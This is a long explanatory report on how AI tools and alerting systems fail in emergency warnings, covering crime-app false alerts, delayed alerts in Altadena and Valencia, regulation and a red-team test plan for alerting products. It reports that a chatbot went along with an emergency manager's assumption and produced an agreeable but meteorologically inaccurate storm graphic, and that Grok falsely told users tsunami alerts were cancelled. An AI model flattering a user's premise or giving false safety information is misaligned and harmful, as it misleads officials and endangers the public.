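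In January 2026, a National Weather Service office posted a forecast map of part of Idaho with AI-generated labels for "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", towns that do not exist. Anyone who compared the labels with a road map would have caught the error, as would ordinary software that checked each name against an official list. It would have been better to use mapping software that took the labels from that list.

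Most invented details will not be obviously absurd. KBIA (2025) reports that a crime app issued a false shooting alert for "Genevieve County", which does not exist, although Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County. A proofreader in another state might miss the error, though a local would probably notice it. An invented shelter address on a real street would be even harder to spot. The proofreader therefore has to trace every place, time and instruction back to a source, because reading the draft for sense is not enough.

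When a person asks a chatbot about an emergency, no one checks the answer before they read it. On July 29, 2025, after a huge earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled, according to Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*. At the same time, AI-generated videos of giant waves, which could cause false alarm, were drawing millions of views.

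Grok may have invented the cancellation, or it may have misapplied a true report, since officials lift tsunami alerts at different times on different coasts. Either error puts people on the beach in the same danger. Wrongly telling people that an alert is still in force keeps them on high ground for perhaps an extra hour, while a false cancellation can kill them. Under the cost-loss rule, a chatbot should therefore show the current official alert for the user's location, with its time of issue and its wording unchanged. If it cannot retrieve the alert, it should direct the user to the warning centre and not say whether the danger has passed.

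### The exercise that became a shooting in Waco

In July 2026, during a police training exercise in Waco, Texas, a crime-reporting app falsely alerted people that an officer had been injured in a shooting. Cierra Shipley, a police spokesperson, told KXXV (*Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*) that the app had merged radio traffic from a back channel with traffic from the main channel. AI then turned the combined traffic into a report.

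A proofreader might not have noticed anything wrong with that report. Officers rehearsing a shooting talk about a shooting, so the text could have matched the audio closely and still been false. Only someone who knew about the exercise, or who phoned the police to ask, could have stopped the report.

The same thing had happened in Frederick, Colorado, on January 30, when firefighters simulated a fire downtown and an app reported a "commercial blaze". According to Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*, one resident replied online from inside the building that nothing was happening. The fire district decided to hold future exercises on a radio channel the public cannot hear, which is a sound remedy because it does not depend on the apps. Announcing "exercise" over the radio would be weaker, since software that splits and merges recordings can lose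 the word.

Other false alerts began with a misheard phrase. CrimeRadar, an app that summarises public dispatch audio, turned "show me out at" into "shooting at" and sent a false report of a school shooting, according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message terrifying parents and kids*. Futurism's *Radio Slop* reports that police in Bend, Oregon, said the app misheard "Shop with a Cop", a charity event where officers take children to buy toys, and suggested that an officer had been shot. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* found that another app, Citizen, changed a "motor vehicle accident" into a "murder vehicle accident".

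A proofreader would notice "murder vehicle accident" because it makes no sense, but would need to hear the recording to catch "shooting at", which reads normally. As models write more fluently, fewer of their errors show up as odd phrases. Listening would not have helped in Waco, where the exercise itself sounded like an emergency.

Review also takes time. On one Wednesday in February 2026, CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports for the area around Longmont, Colorado. Many were accurate, but at least one, about an apartment fire that nobody had reported to the city, was false. If that day was typical, residents would see at least one false report every day. At two minutes per post, a person would need about two hours a day to check the posts for this one area. A company could instead reserve human checks for the reports most likely to cause panic. Nextdoor, a neighbourhood app, has taken a similar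 step by adding verification for reports of mass shootings and wildfires. It did so after an alert about a gunman at a federal building in Boulder, which its AI supplier had taken from an old online post. Worried residents phoned the city's dispatchers, who had to handle the calls while the police tried to find out what was happening.

CrimeRadar relies partly on a disclaimer that users should verify its reports with official sources. But the disclaimer appears when someone opens the alert, so people who read only the notification on a locked phone may never see it. CrimeRadar and Nextdoor also delete posts they find to be wrong. Dionne Waugh, a Boulder police spokesperson, objected that people cannot learn from a deletion whether the event happened. Los Angeles County both cancelled its false alert and sent a corrected message, and the two companies could also send corrected messages to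 everyone who received the original.

### The Hurricane Isaias graphic

According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Hurricane Isaias was approaching the coast of Alabama and Florida on October 9, 2026, and came ashore as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot to help focus local officials and organisations on the danger to the county, then published the resulting graphic. It showed where the storm might strike the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of violent wind that descends from high in a storm.

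After the graphic was published, a meteorologist noticed that it was inaccurate and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," Myers told Bittle.

The manager's aim was reasonable, since a regional forecast can leave a county unsure how much of the danger applies to it. But the manager assumed there was a local threat to illustrate. A forecaster given the same request could have first checked whether the evidence supported one. Chatbots tend to go along with the user's assumptions, partly because companies train them on ratings from people who prefer agreeable answers.

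That tendency makes the person who asked for the graphic a poor choice to check it. The manager saw the expected danger in the expected place, and probably lacked the training to judge a claim about a sting jet, which meteorologists mostly associate with winter storms outside the tropics. A wrong map can also lead residents inside the marked area to leave unnecessarily, and those outside it to conclude that they are safe.

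An official who asks a language model for a calmer version of an evacuation order may get one that makes leaving sound optional. FEMA advises writers to state definitely what is known and what is unknown, and not to guess. Asking for a more frightening or more soothing message makes a model less likely to meet that standard, even when every fact in its notes is correct.

Better prompts can help. The manager could have given the chatbot the official forecast and asked what it showed for the county, including any reason to think the risk was low. A stronger safeguard is review by a second person who knows the subject and did not make the request. Before a hurricane, a county has hours or days to have its local weather service office check a graphic. An ammonia leak leaves no time for that, so experts should check the templates in advance, and the official should only have to fill in the place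 and time.

If staff ignore a ban on AI, the ban makes this kind of review harder. Someone who has broken the rule to make a graphic has a reason not to tell colleagues where it came from, and they then have no reason to check it more closely. An agency that permits one approved tool can require staff to label the output, keep the prompt and get a second signature before publishing.

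## Warnings that came too late under human control: Altadena and Valencia

Every extra check on a warning takes time, and in two recent disasters people waited hours for a phone alert after the first evidence of danger. The Eaton Fire killed 19 people in and around Altadena, a foothill town in Los Angeles County, in January 2025. Floods killed 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia in October 2024, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. Officials in both places used conventional alerting software, not AI, that sent nothing until a person decided to issue a warning.

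### The night of the Eaton Fire

Lake Avenue divides Altadena into east and west. The fire broke out at 6:18 p.m. on January 7, and eastern Altadena received evacuation orders within about an hour. Western Altadena received its first orders at 3:25 the next morning. According to a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter, it never received an evacuation warning, the milder message that tells people to get ready and lets those who need more time leave early. All but one of the 19 deaths were in western Altadena.

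Most of the times below come from a review that the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, wrote for Los Angeles County's supervisors. The county published the extracts on the Eaton Fire. The 9:30 p.m. entry comes from a Fire Safety Research Institute timeline, and the last entry from Citygate Associates, consultants the county fire department hired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Wind grounds all aircraft, so commanders can no longer see the fire from above |
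| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, none of them for west Altadena |
| About 9:30 p.m. | First signs that the fire is moving towards west Altadena |
| 10:50 p.m. | Reports begin of fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A building west of Lake Avenue is on fire, the first that investigators could later confirm |
| 2:18 a.m. | Firefighters report by radio that the fire front seems to be moving west along the foothills |
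| About 3:00 a.m. | Commanders tell the alerting team to send more orders and warnings |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders go out for areas west of Lake Avenue |
| About 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

Citygate concluded that commanders did not delay the orders, according to Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026). It compared the orders with the main fire front, which arrived 1 hour and 48 minutes after they were issued. But the orders came two and a half hours after the first confirmed building fire. The second comparison matters more to residents, because wind carries embers far ahead of the front, where they can set houses on fire. The Associated Press also found that orders for some Altadena neighbourhoods came long after houses there had burned down.

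The California State Auditor, independent of the fire department, published a less favourable assessment in December 2026. *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that nine groups of evacuation zones in the Eaton Fire received phone alerts only once the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. All 19 deaths occurred in those nine groups. The auditors did not establish that late alerts caused any of the deaths, and acknowledged that fast spread, severe wind and the lack of aircraft had made it hard to tell which areas were at risk.

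McChrystal's reviewers played down the 10:50 p.m. reports because none of the addresses the 911 callers gave appears in the state's list of damaged buildings. That is weak evidence that the callers were wrong, since they may have seen burning trees or a small fire that somebody put out. Thomas Cova, a geographer at the University of Utah who studies wildfire alerts, told Jarvie and Toohey of the Los Angeles Times that the reports of fire in west Altadena should have set off "all sorts of red lights".

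Fire department staff in the field told the earlier McChrystal inquiry that shortly before midnight they had suggested evacuating the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada. Commanders did not remember the suggestion. The later Citygate inquiry found a text message showing that communications at 11:24 p.m. concerned Sierra Madre, a city to the east where two zones were already under evacuation orders. This makes it less likely that commanders ignored a direct request to evacuate west Altadena, though it does not rule out an unrecorded conversation.

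### Where the two and a half hours went

The delay between the first confirmed burning building and the order had three parts: 83 minutes until the radio report, another 42 until commanders asked for the alert, and another 25 until the alerting team sent it.

During the first part, commanders did not recognise the danger and believed that every area at risk already had a warning or an order. Satellite images from FireGuard, a National Guard programme, later helped reviewers trace the fire's path. The fire department lists FireGuard among the tools it has adopted since the fire, which suggests that commanders were not using it that night. The department is also testing a commercial satellite service that can track embers when aircraft cannot fly.

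The 42 minutes are harder to judge. Citygate says commanders acted immediately on the radio report, and they had to work out which zones to add. But Los Angeles County (2025), summarizing McChrystal's findings, describes its evacuation policies as "outdated, unclear and contradictory" and says they did not spell out who was responsible for issuing warnings and orders.

Passing the decision from the command post to the alerting team by phone or text, and entering the zones in the Genasys software, took the last 25 minutes. McChrystal found that these steps usually took 20 to 30 minutes, according to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). That was faster than the 30 to 60 minutes under the old system, but far slower than the six minutes Genasys advertises. Only four employees had training on the new software, and the emergency office had sent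 an experienced employee out of town to a training event. The head of Genasys told shareholders that the delay in west Altadena was not a technical error, FireRescue1 reports. The timeline supports this, since nobody asked for the alert until about 3 a.m.

In Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review*, McChrystal's main conclusion was that there was "no single point of failure". A review ordered by California's governor similarly found in October 2026 that the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for them (Becker, 2026, *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*). Both are probably right about the disaster as a whole. In west Altadena, though, more than half of the delay came before the radio report that changed commanders' minds, so faster software and clearer rules for sending alerts could have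 removed less than half of it.

Altadena for Accountability, a residents' group, called Citygate's report "deflection without accountability", according to *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026). Associated Press' *California announces investigation into delayed evacuation orders during LA-area wildfire* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general opened a civil rights investigation in February 2026 into how the delays affected west Altadena, a historically Black community. Citygate found no evidence of bias in the commanders' decisions, but late orders can harm one community more than another even if nobody intended it.

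### The flood alert in Valencia

The storm that hit Valencia was a *dana*, the Spanish term for a pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere that can bring extreme rain. Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its most serious, soon after 7:30 a.m. on October 29, 2024. The regional government sent its first mass phone alert at 8:11 p.m., more than twelve hours later. It used ES-Alert, Spain's equivalent of the American wireless alerts.

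River readings were more confusing. The Poyo is a normally dry ravine that runs through towns south of the city of Valencia. Around midday, the river authority reported a flow of 264 cubic metres per second. By about 4:15 p.m. it had fallen to 29. The authority's next email about the ravine, at 6:43 p.m., gave 1,686, and at 6:55 p.m. the gauge recorded 2,282 before the flood swept it away. In the two and a half hours between those emails, the readings were still available online, but someone had to check them to see the flow rising.

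Emergency officials were in a coordination meeting from 5 p.m. In a recording made at about that time, the region's deputy director of emergencies said they could send a mass phone message to the inland area of Requena and Utiel, according to Particle.news' summary of court documents, *Court Files Show Valencia Drafted Es-Alert at 18:37*. An analyst emailed a draft at 6:37 p.m., and the alert went out 94 minutes later. The officials were reasonably worried about the Forata dam on the Magro river, but this drew attention away from the Poyo.

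The final message went to the whole province and told people to stay at home instead of seeking higher ground. That may have kept some drivers off flooded roads, but people on ground floors needed to go upstairs.

### What the Valencia judge has and has not decided

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in the flooded town of Catarroja, is investigating possible negligent homicide and injury. An investigating judge in Spain gathers evidence before any trial, so the judge's views are not a verdict. In rulings reported by Crónica Económica, Ruiz Tobarra called the alert "late and erroneous" and wrote that the storm had been foreseen, because the weather agency had announced it.

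Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, is under formal investigation. The judge has ordered a handwriting test connected with a draft of the alert and rejected Pradas' appeal against it. Carlos Mazón, then the regional president, is not under formal investigation. Only a higher court can investigate Mazón, who is still a member of the regional parliament. The judge asked the regional high court to do so in February 2026, and it refused on March 16, according to El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (2026). Mazón has since joined the proceedings as what Marco (2026), in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, calls a kind of potential suspect.

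Mazón's driver testified that the alert sounded while the two were on their way to the coordination centre, Ara reports. If so, officials sent it before Mazón arrived. Mazón's lawyers argue that Pradas was responsible and that the late alert did not cause the deaths, according to Ara's *Mazón rules out any relationship between the sending of Es-Alert* (2026). The claim about the cause of the deaths contradicts the judge's main hypothesis, and no court has settled the question.

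Barrionuevo (2026) reports in *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA* that the investigation will stay open until April 2027 because testimony and forensic reports are still outstanding. In November 2026 the judge began looking into a failed meeting that the regional government had called to warn of the risk at the Forata dam. She also declined to investigate the mayors of the flooded towns, reasoning that they had no legal duty to protect the public in this emergency (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*).

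### Readings that could have triggered an alert

Art Botterell, a retired California emergency official, told ProPublica that warning systems most commonly fail through "failure to initiate warnings in the first place". An automatic trigger addresses this problem with a rule, written in advance, that starts an alert for a named area when a reading passes a threshold. The table shows when some simple triggers would have fired. The ravine threshold is only an illustration.

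| Possible trigger | When it would have fired | Time before the actual alert |
|---|---|---|
| Valencia: any red rain warning | Soon after 7:30 a.m. | Over 12 hours |
| Valencia: Poyo flow above 150 cubic metres per second | By about midday | About 8 hours |
| Altadena: 911 reports of fire west of Lake Avenue | 10:50 p.m. | About 4½ hours |
| Altadena: first confirmed burning building west of Lake Avenue | 12:55 a.m. | 2½ hours |
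| Altadena: firefighters' report that the front is moving west | 2:18 a.m. | 67 minutes |

By four o'clock the flow in the ravine had dropped by almost nine-tenths, so the midday alert would have looked like a false alarm, and people who had moved upstairs might have come down again. The trigger would therefore have needed to reset itself and fire a second time. The flow rose from 29 to 1,686 between the two emails, so it must have passed the threshold of 150 again before the second one. Software connected directly to the gauge would not have had to wait for that email. A threshold of 1,000 would have avoided the midday alarm but given people less warning in the evening.

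Choosing the area to warn would have been just as important. A trigger on the water level at the Forata dam would have warned people along the Magro but missed the towns on the Poyo, so each river needs its own rule and list of places. A red rain warning covers a much larger area than any flood that follows and does not show which ravine will overflow. It would be a better trigger for a message advising people to prepare and avoid travel than for an evacuation order.

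Altadena had no equivalent of a river gauge. A wildfire trigger usually needs the distance between the fire and a neighbourhood, and the right distance depends on how fast the fire is moving and how long people need to get out:

trigger distance = fire speed × (time to send the alert + time to evacuate)

Suppose a fire advances at one mile an hour and a neighbourhood needs two hours to empty. If the county takes 25 minutes to send an alert, it has to decide to send it when the fire is about 2.4 miles away. If it decides when the fire is half a mile away, the distance in the state audit, residents would get the alert five minutes before the fire arrived.

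With aircraft grounded, the data for such a rule would have had to come from satellites, firefighters and 911 callers. The callers' reports existed at the time, and software could have mapped them. Requiring several calls from different addresses would have screened out some mistakes. But embers can start a fire beyond the rule's line, so a calculation based on the fire front's speed would still have given some streets too little time.

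### Counting the false alarms in advance

An agency can estimate how often a trigger would send false alerts by testing it on past data. In Valencia, engineers could apply several thresholds to the Poyo gauge's past readings and count how often each would have sent an alert when no town flooded. In Altadena, engineers could run the same test on 911 records and satellite detections from earlier windstorms.

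Such a test is better at finding false alarms than at showing whether the trigger would catch a real disaster. Before the Eaton Fire, the land west of Eaton Canyon, which includes Altadena, had not burned since the 1930s, so modern records contain almost no real fires there to test a trigger on. Even if a trigger would have caused no false alarms in 20 years of data, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one every seven years, at the usual 95% confidence level.

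A trigger that measures the wrong thing may also do well in this test. The Forata rule might have produced no false alarms in decades, but it would still have been useless to the towns on the Poyo.

### Problems that a faster alert would not solve

Automation would not have given either place more staff. Emergency operators in Valencia testified that only one staff member was working at midday, on a day with nearly 20,000 emergency calls, according to Particle.news' *Judge orders 112 call records and alert logs in Valencia DANA investigation*. In Altadena, the sheriff's department was short of vehicles for evacuations. Most of the 31 people who died in the Eaton and Palisades fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities. An earlier message helps someone who cannot drive only if a neighbour or deputy also comes to the door.

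Even a quick decision to send a warning does not ensure that it arrives. In 2018 a wildfire killed 85 people in and around Paradise, California. *Paradise Revisited* (Graham, 2026) records that a utility worker reported the fire at about 6:20 a.m., that the fire reached the town at 7:44 and that the county began sending alerts at 7:57. An alert at the first report could have given residents more than 80 minutes before the fire arrived. But only about a third of residents had registered for the county's CodeRED alert service, and up to 60% of the alerts to registered users failed to connect. If both figures held across the town, as few as 13% of residents would have received an alert, however early the county sent it. Paradise has since installed 21 sirens.

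Some of these weaknesses come from leaving alerts to thousands of separate local governments. Curry and McKinney (2026), in *No warning-It's time to fix our broken public warning system*, argue for a national system led by the federal government. Such a system could provide trained staff at 3 a.m. to a county that has none, but it would still need someone in the area to report where the fire was.

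An early alert can also do harm if it covers the wrong area or leaves out a danger. The Eaton Fire first spread east, so if the county had ordered all of Altadena to leave at 7 p.m., people from the west could have blocked the roads for those in immediate danger. In Valencia, an urgent message that didn't mention the roads might have sent people out to their cars as the water rose. The deaths in Paradise suggest that staying put was the greater danger, since 73 of the 85 victims were in their homes, seven in cars and five on foot. But those figures cannot show how many more people would have died on the roads if everyone had left at once.

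### Alerts that go out unless someone stops them

A default alert goes out automatically unless a person vetoes it. When the reading passes the threshold, the software calls a named duty officer and starts a countdown. With a ten-minute countdown from the 2:18 a.m. radio report, west Altadena would have received its evacuation orders at 2:28, 57 minutes earlier than it did. In Valencia, a countdown starting when the analyst emailed the draft would have ended at 6:47 p.m., 84 minutes before the actual alert.

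Sending alerts by default helps when officials are asleep, when they disagree, and when nobody is sure who is in charge, because the alert goes out unless somebody takes responsibility for stopping it. This partly answers the objection that automation leaves unclear authority in place, but only if one person holds the power to stop an alert. If everyone at a meeting can stop it, the official most afraid of a false alarm decides for all of them.

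A default would not have helped if the officer had confidently stopped the alert. Around midnight, commanders in Altadena believed that the fire was not moving west, so they might have cancelled a message to west Altadena in good faith. If the readings are still above the threshold after a short time, perhaps 20 minutes, the software should prompt the officer again, so that one wrong judgement at midnight does not keep people uninformed until 3 a.m. It should also record who stopped the alert and why.

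In an invented example, a trigger goes off ten times in ten years, but only once for a real fire. Under human approval, officials have a 60% chance of sending the real warning in time, and they also send one of the nine false ones. Under a default, the real warning has a 95% chance of going out in time, but three false ones go out too. Using the earlier figures for the imagined California town, $40 million for the loss averted and $400,000 for each evacuation, the default saves an average of $14 million more and adds $800,000 in evacuation costs. It remains the better choice until it causes 35 extra false evacuations per real fire, or fewer if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

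A county could also send only evacuation warnings by default and leave orders to its commanders. If a warning costs a tenth as much as an order and averts half the loss, it is worth sending when the chance of fire is above 0.2%, compared with 1% for an order. With that default, West Altadena would probably have had some notice before 3:25 a.m., and families who needed longer to leave could have started earlier.

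Before relying on such a rule, a county could run it for a few fire seasons without sending its warnings, much as the Copenhagen researchers hid half of their cardiac-arrest alerts. The software would record when it would have warned each zone, and staff would compare those times with how the fires spread and with their own decisions.

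## What testing and contract terms the rules demand

A county that lets software send alerts by default, or asks a tired official to approve them, needs evidence that the software will work when a disaster has damaged the equipment around it. European and American rules require such evidence for only some of the systems in a warning chain, and they do not cover most of the alerting software in the cases discussed so far.

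### Europe's rules for AI on emergency calls

Annex III, point 5(d), of the EU's AI Act lists AI "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" as high-risk (European Union, 2024). The same point covers AI that dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, sets their priorities, or ranks patients in emergency care.

A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The company has to identify foreseeable harms, including those from predictable misuse, and test the system before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make the system resistant to faults and deliberate manipulation. The system must automatically log its operation so that investigators can reconstruct what it recommended. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits,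 override it and stop it. They should also know about automation bias, a danger named in the Act. An emergency centre that uses the system has to assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months.

The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* describes the law as a framework for keeping control of AI rather than a set of rigid rules. A model that missed 15% of cardiac arrests, as Copenhagen's did, could comply if the supplier declared the figure and could justify it as appropriate. Suppliers of emergency-call software assess themselves, with no required outside check, because outside assessment within Annex III currently applies only to biometric systems such as face recognition, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

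That regulation also postponed the duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards and the national supervisory bodies were late. The EU published the new date nine days before the original deadline.

Products on the market before then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the model, not just the copies already sold, so a supplier could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same version. For systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include most emergency-call software, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. Until then, a supplier that substantially improves its model has to meet the full requirements immediately, while a competitor that leaves an old model unchanged does not.

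The European Commission's guidance in *Essential Services* gives examples of what point 5(d) covers. The table applies them to systems like those in the earlier cases, assuming each was in use in Europe. Some answers are inferences from the examples.

| Type of system | Does point 5(d) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts to a call-taker about a possible cardiac arrest, as in Copenhagen | Yes, the Commission gives almost exactly this example |
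| Prompts to send a caller to a nurse line, as in Seattle | Almost certainly, because they classify calls |
| Transcription of calls | No, as long as the software does not rate the call |
| Wildfire prediction | Only if it triggers a dispatch or recommends where to send crews |
| Cameras that detect smoke | Probably not, if they only raise the alarm |
| Earthquake alerts to the public | No, because they do not dispatch anyone |
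| Software that drafts, targets or sends public warnings | No, for the same reason |

Point 5(d) therefore leaves out most of the warning chain. All the duties above would apply to an AI program that decides which ambulance leaves first, but this category does not impose any of them on one that writes an evacuation order for a million people.

Software that works on emergency calls falls inside the category if it uses the words "not breathing" to rate a call's urgency, but not if it only picks out those words for the call-taker. Either tool can mislead the call-taker if it gets the caller's words wrong. The Commission also excludes AI that manages emergency-call traffic on the network, though it accepts that such AI may affect whether the service is available.

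These boundaries could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on point 5(d), and the Commission must assess every year whether to amend the list.

### American rules that bind only federal agencies

The closest American equivalent is a pair of April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies spend and manage. M-25-21 governs agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22 governs their purchases of it. In July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda still included both and showed no replacement. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the Biden and Trump administrations' rules on AI use to the same decade of advocacy, which may explain why the main safeguards survived a change of president.

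In M-25-21, OMB calls an AI use "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services or for weapon detection in law enforcement is high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real-world results and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to document these steps, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

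Some of these rules suit purchased software well. An agency that cannot see the supplier's code must test the system from outside, either by querying it and examining the answers or by giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results. Querying the system directly is safer because the supplier cannot select what it reports. OMB also accepts that an AI safety mechanism may have to act before anyone can approve it, as an earthquake alert does, and requires another suitable form of oversight in that case.

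Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

The phrase "principal basis" creates a larger gap. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that agencies have often concluded that AI is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision. The safeguards then do not apply. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, took a similar view of AI that evaluates job applicants, provided an official independently reviews the data and logic.

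Seattle's nurse-line prompts would almost certainly be high-risk under the European rules, even though the dispatcher makes the decision. A federal agency that used them could argue that the dispatcher's role means they are not high-impact. That argument would be weak under the personnel office's condition, because a dispatcher with a caller on the line has no time to review the data behind a prompt.

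M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply to Seattle or to the other cities, counties and states that run most 911 centres and send most local alerts. OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, such as CodeRED, Genasys ALERT and probably ShakeAlert. The National Weather Service's translator is a federal AI system, but whether it counts as high-impact is debatable. OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision, whereas a translated tornado warning informs a resident's decision. The translator could still qualify under the general definition, which includes effects on human health and safety.

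M-25-21 mostly offers advice on purchasing, suggesting that agencies keep the rights to their data and any improvements to it, and consider terms that prevent supplier lock-in. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds rules for buying language models, under an executive order against ideological bias in AI. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that new AI contract language from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, was due to take effect on October 19, 2026. Local buyers may copy any of these terms.

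### FEMA's unfinished certification programme

Congress has ordered checks on alerting software whether or not it uses AI. According to Witmer's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS) Program Status*, a December 2019 law requires FEMA to certify alerting authorities every year and to certify the tools they use. FEMA had a year to write minimum requirements covering how officials cancel an alert, how they test the software without sending a real alert, and whether one person acting alone can send one. Developers would also have to give FEMA a copy of each version of their software before any local government used it.

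That last provision might have mattered in Los Angeles, where Genasys told its customers that the error was in version two. But on December 12, 2024, four weeks before the false alert, FEMA was still developing the programme. *Software Certification Program* (Hagood, 2024), a presentation by the head of IPAWS engineering, describes four steps, in which a company enrols and submits documents, and FEMA then tests the product and reports the results. FEMA drew the requirements mainly from standards for cybersecurity, accessibility and the connection to its gateway. One of the programme's goals is to "Minimize Inaccurate Alerts", but a product could meet every security standard and still replace a missing target area with a whole county. Certification would detect that fault only if FEMA tested products with incomplete messages.

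In May 2025 the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia reported that FEMA had not fully implemented certification for users or for software suppliers. It is unclear whether FEMA has finished either programme since. In July 2025 FEMA still only "encouraged" suppliers to try their products in its development environment. Juvare's *Unified Command Platform IPAWS Messaging 4.5 Release Notes* (2026) describe a newer requirement that each alert carry an official identifier for the software that produced it. The identifier should help FEMA trace a faulty alert to a product, but it does not show that anyone has tested the product.

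FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* describes a mandatory monthly demonstration in which each authority composes a message and successfully sends it through a training version of the gateway. This keeps staff in practice, but 12 successes in a year are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. A routine test over a working network also shows little about what would happen in a disaster.

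### Acceptance tests, exercises and red teams

An acceptance test checks whether a product does what the contract promises before the buyer puts it into use. Staff draw an area, write a message, send it to a test server and compare the result with the specification. This is a good way to find missing features and faults that occur every time, such as a template that exceeds the 360-character limit. It finds few problems in situations the contract doesn't describe. For example, staff are unlikely to test what happens when a connection drops if the contract never mentions it.

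An emergency exercise tests the organisation as well as its tools. Officials responding to an imaginary flood may discover that only one employee knows the password, or that two managers each expect the other to give the order. But staff may send only one or two alerts during an exercise, which is too few to expose an intermittent fault. Organisers may also keep the software running throughout so that everyone can finish the scenario, which leaves the response to an outage untested.

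Red teaming starts from the outcome the county most fears, such as a false evacuation order or an alert that isn't sent and triggers no error message. The testers look for any way to cause it, and may break connections, corrupt data or mislead staff. They have the best chance of finding faults that nobody thought to specify. But their success depends on their imagination, and finding no faults doesn't prove that a product is safe.

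The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School shows how the results might differ. An acceptance test would have confirmed that cancellations arrive, as this one did. An exercise that included the principal might have shown that a person watching the video can miss the text. A red team told to get police sent to a cancelled alert might have found that it could do so through the school resource officer.

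### A red-team plan for one alerting product

In this example, a county is about to buy a product for floods and other emergencies. The product reads river gauges, uses AI to summarise emergency calls and radio traffic, drafts alerts, and sends them to IPAWS once an official approves them. The testers use a copy that is connected to FEMA's test environment and cannot send alerts to the public's phones. The numbers in the table are suggestions that a county could adjust.

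| Test | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Interrupt the connection at different moments in 300 transmissions | Each alert arrives complete, or does not leave and the screen shows this within 10 seconds |
| Missing target area | Remove the area from a finished alert | The software holds the alert, shows what is missing, and never substitutes a larger area without the official's confirmation |
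| Shared sensor fault | Feed in false high readings from several gauges on one data link | The software counts them as one source and tells the official why |
| Training message taken as real | Play radio traffic from an exercise, including parts in which nobody mentions that it is one | The draft stays marked "unconfirmed", and the software blocks approval until the official records a check with the agency involved |
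| Hoax call | Play several staged calls about one invented emergency | Every call reaches a person, and the software does not present the calls as independent confirmation |
| Failed cancellation | Block the first attempt to cancel an alert | The screen shows the alert as live until the gateway confirms the cancellation, and staff can send a correction within five minutes |
| Supplier outage | Switch the product off at night without telling the duty staff | The staff send a correct test alert by another route within 15 minutes, using data the county holds |

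A product that rarely sent an alert could pass most of these tests, so each test needs a matching emergency that must get through. For the sensor fault, testers can replay a real flood with the shared link down and only two gauges still reporting. They can add a genuine injury to the training exercise and mix real emergencies, some reported in synthetic speech, with the hoaxes. When the target area is missing, an official who restores it should be able to send the alert within a minute.

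Disasters also cause several failures at once. Seven faults make 21 possible pairs, and testers could begin with the most likely ones, such as losing the network during a cancellation.

The 300 interrupted transmissions are probably enough to expose a one-in-100 fault, as in the Los Angeles example, but the county cannot hold 300 night-time drills. One successful drill shows that the backup procedure can work, but gives little evidence of how often it will.

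The supplier can help set up the tests, but somebody else should score them. The county should repeat them after every significant update, because a mistake during an update contributed to Japan's false earthquake alarm of October 2026. All seven tests are based on past failures, so the testers should keep part of their time for tests they devise themselves.

### Writing protection into the contract

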